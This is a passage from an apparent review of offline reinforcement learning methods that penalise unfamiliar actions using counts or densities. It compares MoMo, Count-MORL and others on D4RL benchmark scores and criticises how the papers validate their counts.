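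MoMo also uses M to stop simulations early. It stops when the product of the M values along the simulated path falls below 0.95. If every step had an M of 0.99, the simulation would stop at the sixth step. Count-MORL always simulates a fixed number of steps and relies on the penalty alone. MoMo needs only one prediction network, because it doesn't use disagreement between networks to measure uncertainty.

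Like a density, M doesn't reflect the size of the dataset. The training loss is smallest when M equals p/u, capped at 1, where p is the density of recorded actions in a state and u is the density of uniformly sampled ones. Because of the cap, all actions more common than under uniform sampling count as equally familiar. For data from a uniformly random policy, p/u is about 1 everywhere and the penalty nearly vanishes.

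The ablation fits this analysis. Removing the penalty from the Q-network's target, while keeping it in the policy's training, lowered the average score over 12 locomotion datasets from 80.9 to 70.7. But on the three random datasets, two scores rose and one fell slightly. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt suggest that the Morse network is hard to train on random actions.

### Scores on shared datasets

All four methods have scores on the same 12 combinations of robot and data source. The "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" from that policy's training history, and "medium-expert" from a mixture of medium and expert behaviour. Each figure below averages the published scores for three robots. SAC-RND subtracts the error of random network distillation, and MOBILE penalises uncertainty in the values of the next states its networks predict.

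| Method | Learned model | Random | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPC-SAC | No | 24.0 | 77.1 | 79.8 | 102.9 | 70.9 |
| SAC-RND | No | 27.3 | 85.3 | 81.4 | 107.5 | 75.4 |
| Codebook counts | No | 24.8 | 84.9 | 87.1 | 106.9 | 75.9 |
| Count-MORL | Yes | 31.2 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 107.9 | 78.8 |
| MOBILE | Yes | 29.7 | 89.6 | 88.5 | 107.9 | 78.9 |
| MoMo | Yes | 28.2 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 111.8 | 80.9 |

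Explicit counts show no clear advantage. Codebook counts score half a point above SAC-RND, and Count-MORL scores level with MOBILE and two points below MoMo. On the three expert datasets for the robotic hand, MoMo averaged 122.6, well above both GPC-SAC and the codebook method.

MoMo also had the least tuning, with one set of settings for all locomotion tasks and another for the hand. The codebook method and GPC-SAC changed the penalty coefficient between datasets. GPC-SAC also varied the length of training from 200 to 3,000 rounds, and a designer who can't test policies has no obvious way to choose that length.

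Small differences in score between papers mean little here, because the scores may come from different versions of D4RL. The three count papers used version 2, while the main text on MoMo doesn't specify a version. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt copied several scores for competing methods from papers that, according to Kim and Oh, used version 0. Version differences don't explain every discrepancy, though. For conservative Q-learning on Hopper medium-replay, Kim and Oh report 98.3 and Shen and Huang report 35.9, both on version 2. The 35.9 may be a copying error, since that score and its standard deviation also appear in the same table for another method on a HalfCheetah dataset.

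### Counts checked only in small grids

None of these papers compares its counts with the true density of data in a continuous task. Kim and Oh compared their estimates with the true counts in four 8-by-8 mazes, where the 256 state-action pairs recur exactly, and every estimate matched. The autoencoder needed 20 bits to give each pair its own code. The test shows that the autoencoder can keep 256 pairs apart, but it doesn't show whether it groups continuous pairs sensibly.

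*Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* ran a similar test on grids of up to 16 by 16 squares, but only to check the counters. To show that the method recognises unfamiliar actions, it reports that the autoencoder's error was higher on noisy and random data than on the original data. That result supports using the error as the penalty, as Rezaeifar and colleagues did, but does not test the counts. Shen and Huang report no test against known counts. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt show that a Morse network picks out eight clusters of recorded actions in a two-dimensional example, but all eight clusters have the same number of records.

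The benchmark scores don't prove that low counts mark the pairs with the largest value errors, or that the agents would do worse if the counts were wrong. A penalty on the actions a policy proposes may help just by making the agent more pessimistic, and none of the count papers' main results include a version that subtracts the same constant regardless of the count. One could test the counts directly by deleting the records from a known region of a dataset, retraining the code and checking whether the counts there fall towards zero.
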